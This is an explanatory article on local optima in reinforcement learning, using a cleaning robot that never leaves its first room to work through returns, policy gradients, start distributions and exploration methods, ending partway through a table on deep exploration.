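# Locally optimal policies in reinforcement learning, and the cleaning robot that ignores unvisited rooms

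## A cleaning robot with two rooms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent can settle on a way of behaving, or policy, that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would earn far more. Researchers call such a policy locally optimal and describe the agent as stuck in a local optimum.

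Suppose a household robot earns reward for each room it cleans. After long training, it cleans its starting room quickly and thoroughly, then stops. It never enters the other rooms, so it misses most of the available reward. The robot is physically able to cross the hall, but it never explored far enough during training to receive the reward for cleaning the rest of the house.

Writers on AI safety often use cleaning robots to illustrate objectives that fail to capture what the designers wanted. The Future of Life Institute (2016), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, gives the examples of a robot that shuts off its visual sensors and one that knocks down vases. The robot that ignores unvisited rooms, by contrast, has a correct objective. A closer example appears in the *Introduction* to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), where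 a mobile robot must decide whether to "enter a new room in search of more trash" or head for its charging station. That robot decides based on its battery level and how easily it has found the charger before, whereas the stuck robot has no experience of other rooms.

### States, actions and rewards

Engineers train robots because programming them by hand is hard. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that it is difficult to interpret a rich stream of sensor data and turn it into motor commands. Reinforcement learning replaces much of that work with a feedback signal that measures how well the robot is doing.

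Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard description of the problem as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The state should include everything about the past that affects the future. For a cleaning robot that might mean its position, its battery charge and a list of the floors that are still dirty. Actions can be as fine as the voltage on a wheel motor or as coarse as "clean this room".

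Many tasks divide into episodes. An episode runs from a starting state to an end, and then the agent starts afresh, regardless of what happened before. One cleaning job is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the agent's task is to make it as large as possible on average. A robot therefore does well to accept a reward of −1 now if doing so gains it 50 later.

Some tasks give later rewards less weight. The designer then chooses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and defines the return as

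G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and so on. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full. With γ = 0 only the next one counts, and the agent is, in Sutton and Barto's word, "myopic". With γ = 0.9, a reward of 50 that arrives at the fourth step adds 50 × 0.9³, or about 36, to the return.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each available action a probability in each state. Part of a policy might be "in the hall, go forward with probability 0.1 and turn back with probability 0.9", or it might be "always turn back", which puts all the probability on one action. In this framework, learning means changing the policy based on experience.

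To change its policy sensibly, the agent needs a measure of how good its options are. The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action is the average return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy. Both values depend on the policy, and this dependence causes much of the trouble described below. For example, a hallway that leads to a valuable room has a low value for a robot that always turns back halfway, because the robot never reaches the room.

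### The corridor house

In this example, which is small enough to work out by hand, a house has a start room A and a more valuable room B, with a corridor of three cells between them. The robot begins every episode in room A. It can either clean the room, which gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode, or step into the corridor, which gives a reward of −1.

In each corridor cell, the robot chooses again whether to go on or to walk back to room A, clean it and finish. Each step forward gives a reward of −1. Walking back from cell k gives a total of −k, and cleaning room A then gives +10. The step from the third cell into room B also gives −1, plus +50 for finishing the whole house. The discount factor is 1, so later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The robot's location can serve as the state because cleaning room A alone ends the episode, so room A is always dirty when the robot is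 in the corridor.

Five courses of action are possible.

| What the robot does | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans room A and finishes | +10 | 10 |
| Turns back at cell 1 | −1 out, −1 back, +10 | 8 |
| Turns back at cell 2 | −2 out, −2 back, +10 | 6 |
| Turns back at cell 3 | −3 out, −3 back, +10 | 4 |
| Goes all the way to room B | −4 out, +50 | 46 |

Every partial trip to the other room earns less than no trip at all. Each further cell lowers the robot's return by 2, 1 for the way out and 1 for the way back, so the return falls from 10 to 4 as the robot goes further. One more step completes the trip and raises the return to 46. A robot that compares its usual behaviour with slightly longer trips will conclude that going further lowers its return, which is true for every trip short of the full one.

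A longer corridor makes the dip deeper. With n cells, the full trip earns 49 − n, while turning back at the last cell earns 10 − 2n. With ten cells, these are 39 and −10. The trip to room B is better than staying as long as the corridor has no more than 38 cells. Discounting lowers the value of the distant room but doesn't change the order here. At γ = 0.9, the full trip through three cells is worth about 33, more than three times what the robot gets by staying.

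The penalty of 1 per step in this house is a common way to discourage dawdling. Sutton and Barto give the example of a maze in which the robot receives −1 for every time step before it escapes. They also advise designers to reward only what they want done and not intermediate steps, since an agent may learn to collect those rewards without doing the job, like a chess program that learns to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. The corridor house follows this advice by rewarding the robot for clean rooms but not for walking towards them. The owner has specified the task correctly, and as a result the robot receives only penalties in the corridor. Sutton and Barto suggest putting any knowledge of how to do the task into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates instead, but that would help here only if the designer already knew that the robot needed it.

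The action values show where the problem arises. Suppose the robot's policy is to finish immediately in room A and to turn back if it is ever in the corridor. The second column below gives the value of finishing or turning back in each place. The third gives the value of going on for one step and then following the same policy. The last gives the value of going on for one step and then acting as well as possible.

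| Place | Finish or turn back | Go on, then turn back | Go on, then act as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 10 | 8 | 46 |
| Cell 1 | 9 | 7 | 47 |
| Cell 2 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| Cell 3 | 7 | 49 (reaches room B) | 49 |

In room A and the first two cells, going on looks worse by 2 than giving up if the robot would give up later anyway. Going on is better only in cell 3, where it is worth 49 and giving up is worth 7. A robot that learned this could then raise its estimate for going on in cell 2 to 48, and then revise its estimates for cell 1 and room A. The correction has to start in cell 3, at the far end of the corridor, which a robot that gives up early does not reach.

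### Learning from the robot's own data

A robot that knew the whole map and the reward for every action could work out the best policy without moving. The classical method for such cases is dynamic programming, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards. In each state it compares the available actions, using the results it has already computed for the states that come next. In the corridor house it would start at cell 3, choose 49 over 7, use that number at cell 2, and reach a value of 46 for room A after four comparisons.

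Reinforcement learning is for agents without such a map. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) explains that the agent doesn't need complete knowledge of its environment, only the chance to interact with it and collect information. What it collects depends on what it does. Gammelli and colleagues observe this of robots in general, whose movements shape the sensor data they use to build a picture of the world. While the cleaning robot is in room A, for example, its camera takes pictures only of that room.

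The simplest way to learn values is to keep, for each state the agent encounters, an average of the returns that followed. Sutton and Barto note that this average approaches the state's true value as the number of visits grows without limit. If the robot always stays in room A, its average for room A is 10, which is exactly right, but its value for cell 3 is still the number the designer entered at the start.

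The visitation distribution measures how often a policy brings the agent to each state. For episodes of fixed length, *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) defines it in the usual way, as the probability of finding the agent in a given state at a randomly chosen time step. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) gives a variant that applies the discount factor, so early steps count more. Episodes in the corridor house differ in length, so the simplest measure there is the share of all the robot's decisions made in each place.

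Suppose a robot is still experimenting and goes on with probability 0.1 wherever it has the choice. In 10,000 episodes it will, on average, enter the corridor 1,000 times, reach cell 2 100 times and cell 3 10 times, and arrive in room B once. It makes about 90 per cent of its decisions in room A and 9 per cent in cell 1. It makes fewer than one in a thousand in cell 3, which is the only place where the timid policy makes a mistake that the robot could notice in a single step.

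Of the 1,000 trips into the corridor, 900 end at cell 1 with a return of 8, 90 end at cell 2 with 6, nine end at cell 3 with 4, and one ends in room B with 46. The average return is 7.8, compared with 10 for staying in room A. So even with the success included, the robot's records favour staying, and they accurately show what happens when it leaves the room with its present habits. The data from cell 3 favour continuing to room B, but they come from only ten visits.

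If the robot responds by stepping out less often, it gets even less evidence. The trip to room B takes four bold choices in a row, so halving the probability of each makes the trip sixteen times rarer. At a probability of 0.05 per choice, the robot reaches room B once in 160,000 episodes on average. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on a basic training method, describes the same tendency in general terms. The agent explores by sampling actions from its latest policy. Training typically makes that policy less random as the agent exploits rewards it has already found, and the policy may get trapped in a local optimum.

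François-Lavet and colleagues distinguish on-policy methods, which improve the same policy that gathers the data, from off-policy methods, which can also learn from data that a different policy produced. An off-policy learner could learn about room B from another robot's logs, but only if that robot had been there.

To the owner, training can appear to have succeeded, even though the robot earns a return of 10 in a house where 46 is possible and leaves half of the house dirty. The reward is correct, so checking it reveals no error. The return has levelled off, but returns also level off when training succeeds. The robot's estimate of its own performance is accurate too.

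## What it means for a policy to be only locally optimal

The robot that stays in room A earns 10 where 46 is possible, so its policy has an optimality gap of 36. Researchers would call this policy locally optimal, but they use that phrase for three different conditions.

At a local maximum, no small change to the policy raises the average return. On a plateau, small changes raise the return so little that the learning signal is close to zero. At a resting point of the learning process, the data the robot collects don't lead it to change its policy, even if a small change would help. Versions of the corridor house can produce all three situations.

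### One probability for the whole house

Suppose the robot goes on with the same probability p in room A and in every corridor cell, and otherwise finishes or turns back. Its average return J is the sum of the five possible returns, each multiplied by its probability:

J(p) = 10(1 − p) + 8p(1 − p) + 6p²(1 − p) + 4p³(1 − p) + 46p⁴

J(p) = 10 − 2p − 2p² − 2p³ + 42p⁴

Gradient ascent, the basic method for improving such a policy, computes the slope of J at the current p, moves p slightly uphill, and repeats. The slope here is −2 − 4p − 6p² + 168p³. At p = 0 it is −2, so a robot that always stays in room A lowers its return if it starts to leave occasionally. The slope remains negative until p reaches about 0.28, where J has its lowest value, about 9.5, and is positive from there to p = 1.

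The policy the robot learns therefore depends on the value of p at which it starts. It moves towards staying in room A if p starts below 0.28, and towards room B if p starts above that. Its return during training is little help in predicting which will happen. The robot earns 9.51 on average at p = 0.25 and 9.60 at p = 0.35, yet a robot starting at the first value ends up earning 10 and one starting at the second ends up earning 46.

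A longer corridor moves the threshold. With n cells the average return is

J(p) = 10 − 2(p + p² + … + pⁿ) + (39 + n)pⁿ⁺¹

With nine cells, the threshold rises to about 0.70. A robot that chooses evenly between its two actions, as an untrained robot often does, falls below it. It reaches room B once in 1,024 episodes and earns 8.05 on average, and the slope at p = 0.5 is about −7. In the house with three cells, the same robot would be well above the threshold and would learn to clean room B.

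### Plateaus

A plateau appears if the owner removes the step penalty and the reward for cleaning room A alone, leaving only a reward of 50 for finishing the whole house. The average return with three cells becomes 50p⁴. Every increase in p now raises the return, so the only local maximum is the best policy, p = 1. But the slope is 200p³, which is 0.2 at p = 0.1 and 0.0002 at p = 0.01. With nine cells and p = 0.1, the slope is 0.0000005, and the robot finishes the house once in ten billion episodes on average. A robot that estimates the slope from a few thousand episodes, all with a return of zero, will estimate it as exactly zero.

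In *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) study a small environment of this kind, a "ladder" of five states in which only the last gives a reward. The robot starts at the other end with a policy of always going left. They call this policy a local maximum because the slope there is zero. By the usual definition it is a minimum, since it earns nothing and any policy with some chance of going right in every state earns more. The distinction matters for the remedy because a learner on a plateau could climb out in small steps if its measurements were precise enough, whereas at a local maximum no small step would improve the policy, however precise the measurements.

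### A separate probability for each place

A robot that can tell where it is need not use the same probability everywhere. Let p₀ be its probability of leaving room A, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ its probabilities of going on from cells 1, 2 and 3. Then

J = 10 − 2p₀ − 2p₀p₁ − 2p₀p₁p₂ + 42p₀p₁p₂p₃

The list of slopes, one for each probability, is called the gradient, and methods that follow it are called policy gradient methods. When all four probabilities are zero, the slope for p₀ is −2 and the other three slopes are zero. This policy is still a local maximum, because near it the loss from the short trips outweighs the gain from the rare complete trip.

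The maximum is flat, however. A robot that never leaves room A earns 10 regardless of what it would do in the corridor, so p₁, p₂ and p₃ can change without affecting the return. If all three rise above about 0.42, leaving room A increases the return. If all three equal 1, the slope for p₀ is +36. The policy can therefore be changed into the best one without the return ever falling. Raising p₃, then p₂, then p₁ to 1 keeps the return at 10, and then raising p₀ to 1 increases it to 46. Gradient ascent does not take this route because the slopes for the first three changes are zero.

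A policy is a stationary point if the gradient there gives no direction for improvement. It may be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, from which the return rises in some directions and falls in others. The corridor house has a saddle point where p₀ is 0 and the other three probabilities are about 0.42. Leaving room A raises the return if the robot also becomes slightly bolder in the corridor, and lowers it if the robot becomes slightly more timid.

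In *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies*, Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2019) criticise earlier papers for claiming that their algorithms reach locally optimal policies from any starting point, when the proofs only supported convergence to stationary points. They propose a method that occasionally takes a larger step to escape saddle points. They prove that it approaches locally optimal policies with high probability if, among other conditions, the rewards are all positive or all negative. They add that local optima usually perform reasonably well and that saddle points are the bigger problem. The corridor house is an exception, because a method that reliably finds local optima could reliably leave the robot in room A.

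### Resting points of the learning process

The calculations so far assume that the robot knows the exact slopes. In practice it estimates them from its own episodes, so learning can stop at a policy that is not a local maximum. Suppose a robot leaves room A with probability zero but would always go on if it were in the corridor. Its true slope for leaving is +36, but because it never leaves, all its episodes return 10 and it never observes the 46 it would earn by leaving.

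Koren and colleagues state that a policy is stationary under the standard policy gradient if and only if its actions are the best available, given its own later behaviour, in every state it visits. An optimal policy meets the same requirement in every state, visited or not. The timid robot satisfies the weaker condition because its only mistake is in cell 3, which it never visits.

### Two theorems that seem to disagree

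The policy improvement theorem, one of the oldest results in the field, appears to rule out bad local optima. It applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, bounded and discounted rewards, and a next state that depends only on the present state and action. Let Q(s, a) denote the value of action a in state s under the current policy. If that policy is not optimal, changing its action in just one state to some action with a higher Q produces a policy that does at least as well from every starting state and better from at least one. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) summarizes this as "every imperfect agent has a superior neighbor".

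The theorem also holds in the corridor house, where rewards are undiscounted but every episode soon ends. The timid robot's policy has a better neighbouring policy, which differs only in cell 3, where it goes on and gains 42 from there. After that change, going on becomes the better choice in cell 2, then in cell 1 and finally in room A, so four such changes lead to the best policy.

The policy gradient theorem shows why a learner may not make them. For a choice between two actions, it gives the slope for the probability of going on from a place s as

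slope for p(s) = d(s) × [Q(s, go on) − Q(s, turn back)]

where d(s) is the average number of visits to s per episode. The bracket is the quantity that the policy improvement theorem uses. The factor in front of it is the visitation distribution, here as a count rather than a share. For the robot that never leaves room A, the bracket in cell 3 is 42 and the number of visits is 0, so the slope is 0.

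The theorems are therefore consistent. The neighbouring policy earns more when the robot starts in cell 3, but it still earns 10 from room A. Policy improvement compares policies from every state, while the gradient measures only the return from the states where episodes begin.

For the robot that goes on with probability 0.1 everywhere, the slopes are as follows.

| Place | Visits per episode | Gain from going on | Slope |
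|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 1 | −2.18 | −2.18 |
| Cell 1 | 0.1 | −1.78 | −0.178 |
| Cell 2 | 0.01 | +2.2 | +0.022 |
| Cell 3 | 0.001 | +42 | +0.042 |

The largest gain in the house produces a slope about fifty times smaller than the slope produced by the small loss in room A. If the robot follows these slopes, its probability of leaving room A falls from 0.1 to 0, while its probability of continuing from cell 3 rises by only about 0.001. Once it stops leaving room A, the other three probabilities stop changing.

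Raisbeck and colleagues point out that the guarantee of policy improvement often has no practical use. To use it, a learner must know the value of every action in every state, and the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The corridor house has 16 policies that never choose at random, while a house with 100 states and four actions in each has about 10⁶⁰. But they also observe that methods built on this theory tend to lose performance only slowly as problems depart further from its assumptions.

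### Where episodes begin

The designer can change the visit counts by changing the start distribution, the set of states from which training episodes begin. Suppose a quarter of the episodes begin in room A and a quarter in each corridor cell. For the timid robot, the slope for p₃ is then a quarter of 42, or 10.5, and the slopes for the other three probabilities are −0.5 each. The robot therefore learns to go on from cell 3 first. Once p₃ passes 1/21, or about 0.05, the slope for p₂ turns positive. The robot then learns to go on from cell 2, cell 1 and room A in turn, the same order in which dynamic programming would correct those choices.

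Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure how well a start distribution covers a task with a number they call the distribution mismatch coefficient. For each state, it compares the share of time that the best policy spends there with the probability of starting there, and takes the largest ratio:

D = max over states s of (time share of s under the best policy) / (probability of starting in s)

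The best policy in the corridor house makes a quarter of its decisions in each of the four places. If episodes begin evenly in those places, D is 1. If they all begin in room A, D is infinite because the corridor cells have a starting probability of zero. For a method that adjusts the action probabilities directly, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to come within ε of the best return is at most proportional to

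D² × (number of states) × (number of actions) / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

They also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable for methods that use only the gradient, even if the gradient is exact.

Their analysis of the natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient before each step, gives a bound of 2 / ((1 − γ)²ε) updates, which does not depend on D. In this setting the rescaling cancels the weighting by visits, so a gain of 42 in cell 3 counts fully however rarely the robot goes there. But the result assumes that the learner has exact gradient information, and a robot that learns by trial still has to visit cell 3 to discover the gain.

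A good start distribution can be hard to provide. Agarwal and colleagues note that guaranteeing a small D requires knowing where the best policy goes, which is what training is meant to discover. Starting in every state with equal probability keeps D no larger than the number of states, but that number can be very large. Someone must also carry a physical robot to each starting place, though doing this even a few times can test whether its policy is stuck.

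### When a local search cannot get stuck

*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) proves that, in problems where the agent minimises a cost, three conditions together guarantee that a policy gradient method has no bad stationary points. First, the start distribution must cover every part of the problem that the best policy visits. Second, the policy class, the set of policies that the agent's design and inputs allow it to represent, must be closed under policy improvement. If the agent takes any policy in the class and switches, in every state, to the action that looks best assuming it follows the original policy afterwards, the resulting policy must also be in the class. Third, the one-step problem of choosing that improvement must itself have no bad stationary points.

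The proof uses each condition. If a policy is not optimal, an improvement step lowers the cost from some state. Closure means that the agent can represent this step, and the start distribution gives that state some weight in the average cost. The condition on the one-step problem then ensures that some small change in the direction of improvement lowers that average, so the policy cannot be stationary.

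The conditions hold for finite problems in which the agent can choose any action probabilities in each state, and for several classic control problems, including optimal stopping, in which an agent receives successive offers and accepts the first that exceeds a threshold. Bhandari and Russo also show that the guarantee weakens gradually. If the class is closed only up to an error ε, any stationary point is within κε/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where κ measures how well the start distribution covers the problem.

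A policy class can contain the best policy and still have a worse local optimum. Bhandari and Russo show this with an example that has two states, left and right. Staying in the left state carries a penalty of 1 per step, staying in the right state carries none, and moving between them carries a penalty of 2. If the discount factor is above 1/2, the best policy always chooses right. The agent must choose right with the same probability θ in both states. This class contains the best policy, θ = 1, but θ = 0 is also a local optimum.

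DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, work through this example with a discount factor of 0.8 and 60 per cent of episodes starting on the left. The policy θ = 0 has an average cost of 5.4, compared with 1.2 for θ = 1, and gradient methods that start from any θ below about 0.32 converge to the worse policy. At θ = 0, the ideal one-step improvement is to choose left in the left state and right in the right state, but an agent with a single θ cannot represent that policy. Lack of coverage does not explain the failure, because episodes start in both states.

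The corridor robot with a single p has the same limitation. At p = 0, the ideal improvement is to go on only from cell 3, but a single shared probability cannot express that. Even so, changing where episodes start is enough in this case. If they start equally often in room A and each of the three cells, the average return is (34 + 36p + 38p² + 40p³ + 42p⁴)/4, which rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1. This example shows that Bhandari and Russo's conditions, though sufficient for success, are not necessary.

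For tasks of fixed length, Bhandari and Russo need a weaker assumption about the policy class if the agent has separate parameters for each time step: the class must contain an optimal policy. They still require the one-step problem to be well behaved when the agent acts optimally afterwards, and some episodes to begin at later steps. A robot that could not recognise corridor cells but could count its steps would have separate parameters in this sense.

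### What the chain example proves

Bhandari and Russo use a chain of N states to isolate the role of the start distribution. The agent always starts at the left end, where each step carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 2 in the middle states and 0 at the right end. The agent can choose any action probabilities in each state, so the policy class is closed. Over a long enough horizon, the best policy is to always go right.

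Always going left is still a local optimum. The agent never leaves the first state, so the slopes for the other states are zero. In the first state, a single step to the right is worse than staying, because the policy would bring the agent straight back. Bhandari and Russo note that the bad policies shown in earlier work all had small but nonzero gradients.

If the agent moves at random but favours going left, the gradient is not zero but can be exponentially small in the number of states, a bound that Bhandari and Russo credit to Agarwal and colleagues. The gradient shrinks in the same way in the corridor house. For a robot that goes on with probability 0.1, the slope for the last cell is 0.042 with three cells and about 0.00000005 with nine.

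These results hold for exact gradients, so collecting more episodes or measuring returns more precisely would not remove the trap. They do depend on where episodes begin and on the learner using only the gradient. If the learner knows the map, dynamic programming solves the chain easily. The chain also doesn't show that such traps are common. Koren and colleagues tested the ordinary policy gradient on a randomly generated problem with ten states, where rewards were plentiful and the agent could reach any state from any other. The policy gradient did almost as well there as a method that searches ahead.

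### Guaranteed to escape, but slowly

Even where theory guarantees the best policy in the end, the wait can be very long. Many policy gradient methods use the softmax rule, which gives each action a a number θ(a) and makes its probability π(a) proportional to e^θ(a). Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain how this rule can trap a learner in a problem with a single state, where there are no distant rooms to discover. Under the exact gradient, each number changes at the rate

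change in θ(a) = π(a) × U(a)

where U(a), the advantage, is the reward for action a minus the policy's current average reward. An action that the policy rarely takes grows slowly even if it is the best one. Meanwhile, actions with poor rewards pull the average down, which gives a mediocre favourite a positive advantage and strengthens it further.

In one example, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts by choosing them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. The average reward is about 0.15, so the policy's parameter for the second-best action initially grows at a rate of 0.038, about four times faster than the 0.009 for the best action. The policy moves towards the second-best action and takes more than 7,000 updates to escape. Theory guarantees that it will escape, but this can take exponential time in the worst case.

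Mei and Osband shorten the escape time by weighting each action's contribution to the update. The weight depends on the action's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, −log π(a), which is large for rare actions. This preserves most of the influence of rare actions that turn out well and removes almost all the influence of those that turn out badly. In the limiting version, which ignores every action with a negative advantage, the bound on the escape time grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the currently favoured action's probability to the best action's.

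They prove that the limiting version also reaches the best policy in problems with many states, as long as each state has its own parameters. When states share parameters, as in a neural network, they construct a case in which the method stops at a worse policy. In a test on images of handwritten digits, however, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

This would help a robot that already had accurate values for every place, because the algorithm updates every state at each step using exact action values. It does not supply the missing values for cell 3.

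### Looking several steps ahead

DeWeese and Qu attribute the trap to how a policy randomizes its actions. If the agent chooses independently at each step and takes the unusual action with a small probability δ, a path with two unusual actions has a probability of at most δ², and one with four has a probability of at most δ⁴. As δ shrinks, these probabilities become negligible compared with δ. The gradient at a policy that never takes the unusual action therefore reflects only paths that contain it once. In the corridor house, the full trip takes four bold choices in a row, so its benefit appears in J(p) only as the term 42p⁴, whose slope is zero at p = 0.

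One remedy is for the agent to make its choices together, by drawing a complete plan at random, following it for k steps and then drawing again. Suppose the robot has two plans, to go on everywhere or to go on nowhere, and draws the first with probability p.

| Choices per draw, k | Average return | The robot drifts back to room A below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 2p − 2p² − 2p³ + 42p⁴ | p ≈ 0.28 |
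| 2 | 10 − 4p + 40p² | p = 0.05 |
| 3 | 10 − 6p + 42p² | p ≈ 0.07 |
| 4 | 10 + 36p | never |

For k = 2 and k = 3, the slope at p = 0 is even more negative than before, because the robot commits to a longer trip that it then usually abandons. The local optimum disappears only when k is large enough to cover the whole route.

DeWeese and Qu prove that when costs are discounted and at most g per step, every stationary point of this method comes within 8γᵏg/(1 − γ) of the best non-random policy in the class. The bound shrinks exponentially in k and does not depend on the start distribution. It can be loose, though. In the two-state example, the trap is gone by k = 3, but the bound does not rule it out until k = 14.

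The method can require a lot of computation because it evaluates whole plans rather than single actions, and the number of plans can be very large. As k grows, the evaluation gets closer to testing every plan from every state. DeWeese and Qu leave to future work the case where the agent does not know the environment's transitions and costs.

Before each update, Koren and colleagues' method searches m steps ahead, choosing the best action at every step, and uses the policy's own values only at the end of the search. They prove that increasing m never adds stationary points and can remove some, so the worst possible outcome improves or stays the same. Their proof covers the realistic case in which the agent updates its policy only in the states it visits. In that case, no fixed m guarantees the best policy in every environment.

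On the five-state ladder, the search needs a depth of four, and searching deeper doesn't help. In the corridor house, a depth of three is enough. The search follows the best choices as far as cell 3, where continuing is worth 49, and so values leaving room A at 46 instead of 8. With nine cells, the search would need a depth of nine.

The lookahead can make performance worse at first. Koren and colleagues show this in an environment where a reward of +1 lies next to a fall with a penalty of 10. The search finds the reward at once and the agent starts moving towards it, but it has not yet learned to avoid the fall, so its return drops before it recovers. The corridor robot's return would dip in a similar way, because the robot would leave room A before it had changed its habit of turning back.

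The search also needs a model that predicts each action's outcome and reward. This requirement is modest when the map is known, and the computation grows only linearly with depth. But the robot that has never entered room B has no such model of that room.

### Several agents that decide separately

Restricted policy classes also arise when several agents work together but choose their actions independently. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, give an example with two agents and a single state. Each agent chooses action a or b. The pair earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the first agent chooses a with probability p and the second with probability q, the average reward is

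J(p, q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

When both probabilities are below 1/3, each agent does better by choosing b more often, and the pair settles on a reward of 1, which neither agent can improve on by changing its behavior alone. This happens even though every state is visited and both agents see everything. A single controller setting the probability of each pair of actions would not get stuck, because the average reward would be linear in those probabilities.

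The problem is worse when each agent sees only part of the overall state. In a second example, with this restriction, Zhang and colleagues find a stationary point at which one agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs. They therefore guarantee only that, without further help, their algorithm for networks of agents approaches a stationary point.

Adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random each agent's choices are, gives a stronger guarantee. A large enough bonus changes the average reward so that the bad optimum disappears. In the two-agent example, a weight of 0.33 on the bonus leaves a single stationary point, where each agent chooses action a with probability of about 0.998 and the pair earns about 1.99. In general, the agents reach the best policy for the reward plus the bonus, which may differ from the best policy for the reward alone. The proof also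 assumes that the agents explore all parts of the problem, which the robot in room A does not do.

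## Why a robot does not learn about rooms it never visits

Several of the remedies so far assume that the robot already has correct values for the whole house. A robot that learns by trial and error has to estimate those values from its own trips, and its current policy determines which trips it makes.

The robot follows its policy and records the results. The algorithm uses these records to change the policy, and the changed policy produces the next records. If a room never appears in the records, the robot's estimate for that room does not change. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples that do not depend on its own behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the agent's behaviour, and an agent that greedily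 pursues reward may never find a strategy that earns more reward.

### Learners that adjust action probabilities

A policy gradient learner does not need to store an estimate of room B's value. It makes an action more likely if the episodes containing it had higher returns than usual, so room B can influence the policy only through episodes that end there. Miani, Parton and Romito (2021), in *Curious Explorer*, point out that changes in rarely visited states barely affect the average return, even when the agent needs to improve there to get close to the best policy.

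Random sampling makes the problem worse. When the robot goes on with probability 0.5 everywhere, the exact slope of its average return is +15.5, which points towards room B. But it completes the trip only once in 16 episodes on average. If it updates its policy after every 16 episodes, about 36 per cent of the updates are based on batches with no complete trip. In those batches, leaving room A returned 8, 6 or 4 and staying returned 10, so the update makes the robot less likely to go on. A few such batches early in training can push the probability below 0.28, where even the exact slope points back to room A.

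### Learners that estimate values

A value-based learner estimates the value of each action in each place and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, explain that an agent following this rule does not try an action it knows little about if its estimate for that action is low, even though the action might be the best one.

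Suppose the robot starts with an estimate of 0 for every action, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. After each action, it replaces the estimate for that action with the reward it received plus the highest estimate for the next place. If it cleans room A in the first episode, the estimate for cleaning room A rises to 10. The estimate for leaving is still 0, so the robot never leaves.

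If the robot leaves room A in the first episode, the outcome is the same. The first step gives −1 and leads to a cell with an estimate of 0, so the estimate for leaving falls to −1. This happens even if the robot goes on to reach room B, because it makes the update before it learns anything about the rest of the trip. In the second episode, cleaning room A still has its initial estimate of 0, which is higher than −1. The robot cleans the room, raises that estimate to 10 and stays in room A from then on. The estimate for leaving therefore remains at −1, although the best available return from leaving is 46.

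A robot that stored its trips and replayed them from the end would do better, because it would pass the value of room B back along the corridor to room A. This helps only if the first episode reached room B, which has a 1 in 16 chance of happening, because otherwise the robot has no such trip to replay.

### Why random actions are not enough

The usual precaution is to add random actions. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value. Osband and colleagues call this and similar methods dithering.

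To reach room B, the robot must make several unusual choices in a row along the corridor. A robot that flips a coin at every choice reaches room B in 1 of 16 episodes with three corridor cells and in 1 of 1,024 with nine. A robot with ε = 0.1 that has learned to turn back goes on with probability 0.05 at each choice, so with nine cells it reaches room B only once in about ten trillion episodes. Griesbach and D'Eramo (2024), in *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization*, compare such exploration to a random walk, which covers space poorly because each action is chosen independently of the last.

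A value-based robot recovers once it has reached room B, if its noise continues. With three cells, it learns the value of 49 in cell 3 after about 160,000 episodes. It then needs about 8,000 more episodes to carry that value back to cell 2, 400 more to reach cell 1, and 20 more to reach room A. But designers commonly reduce the noise during training, so the robot may have stopped experimenting by then.

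Dithering also wastes most of its experiments. As Osband and colleagues observe, it never stops trying an action that has proved bad. The robot keeps testing whether turning back at cell 1 returns 8, long after thousands of trips have established the answer.

### Deep exploration

Osband and colleagues argue that an agent should consider both what an action reveals immediately and what it lets the agent learn later. They call this deep exploration and illustrate it with an N-by-N grid representing a dive into the sea. The agent starts at the top left and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. A chest at the bottom right contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of -1, with equal probability. Each step to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of -0.01/N, for a total of -0.01 over the whole trip. The agent also has to learn which of its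 two actions moves it right in each cell.

| How the agent explores | What happens | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected reward only | The chest is worth 0 on average and the trip costs something, so the agent avoids it | Never learns |
| Also seeks immediate information | Stops going right once it knows which action does so in the first cell | Never learns |
| Adds random actions | Reaches the chest only by a lucky series of moves | Grows as 2ᴺ |
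| Assumes treasure until proved wrong | Goes right whenever it knows how | Grows as N |
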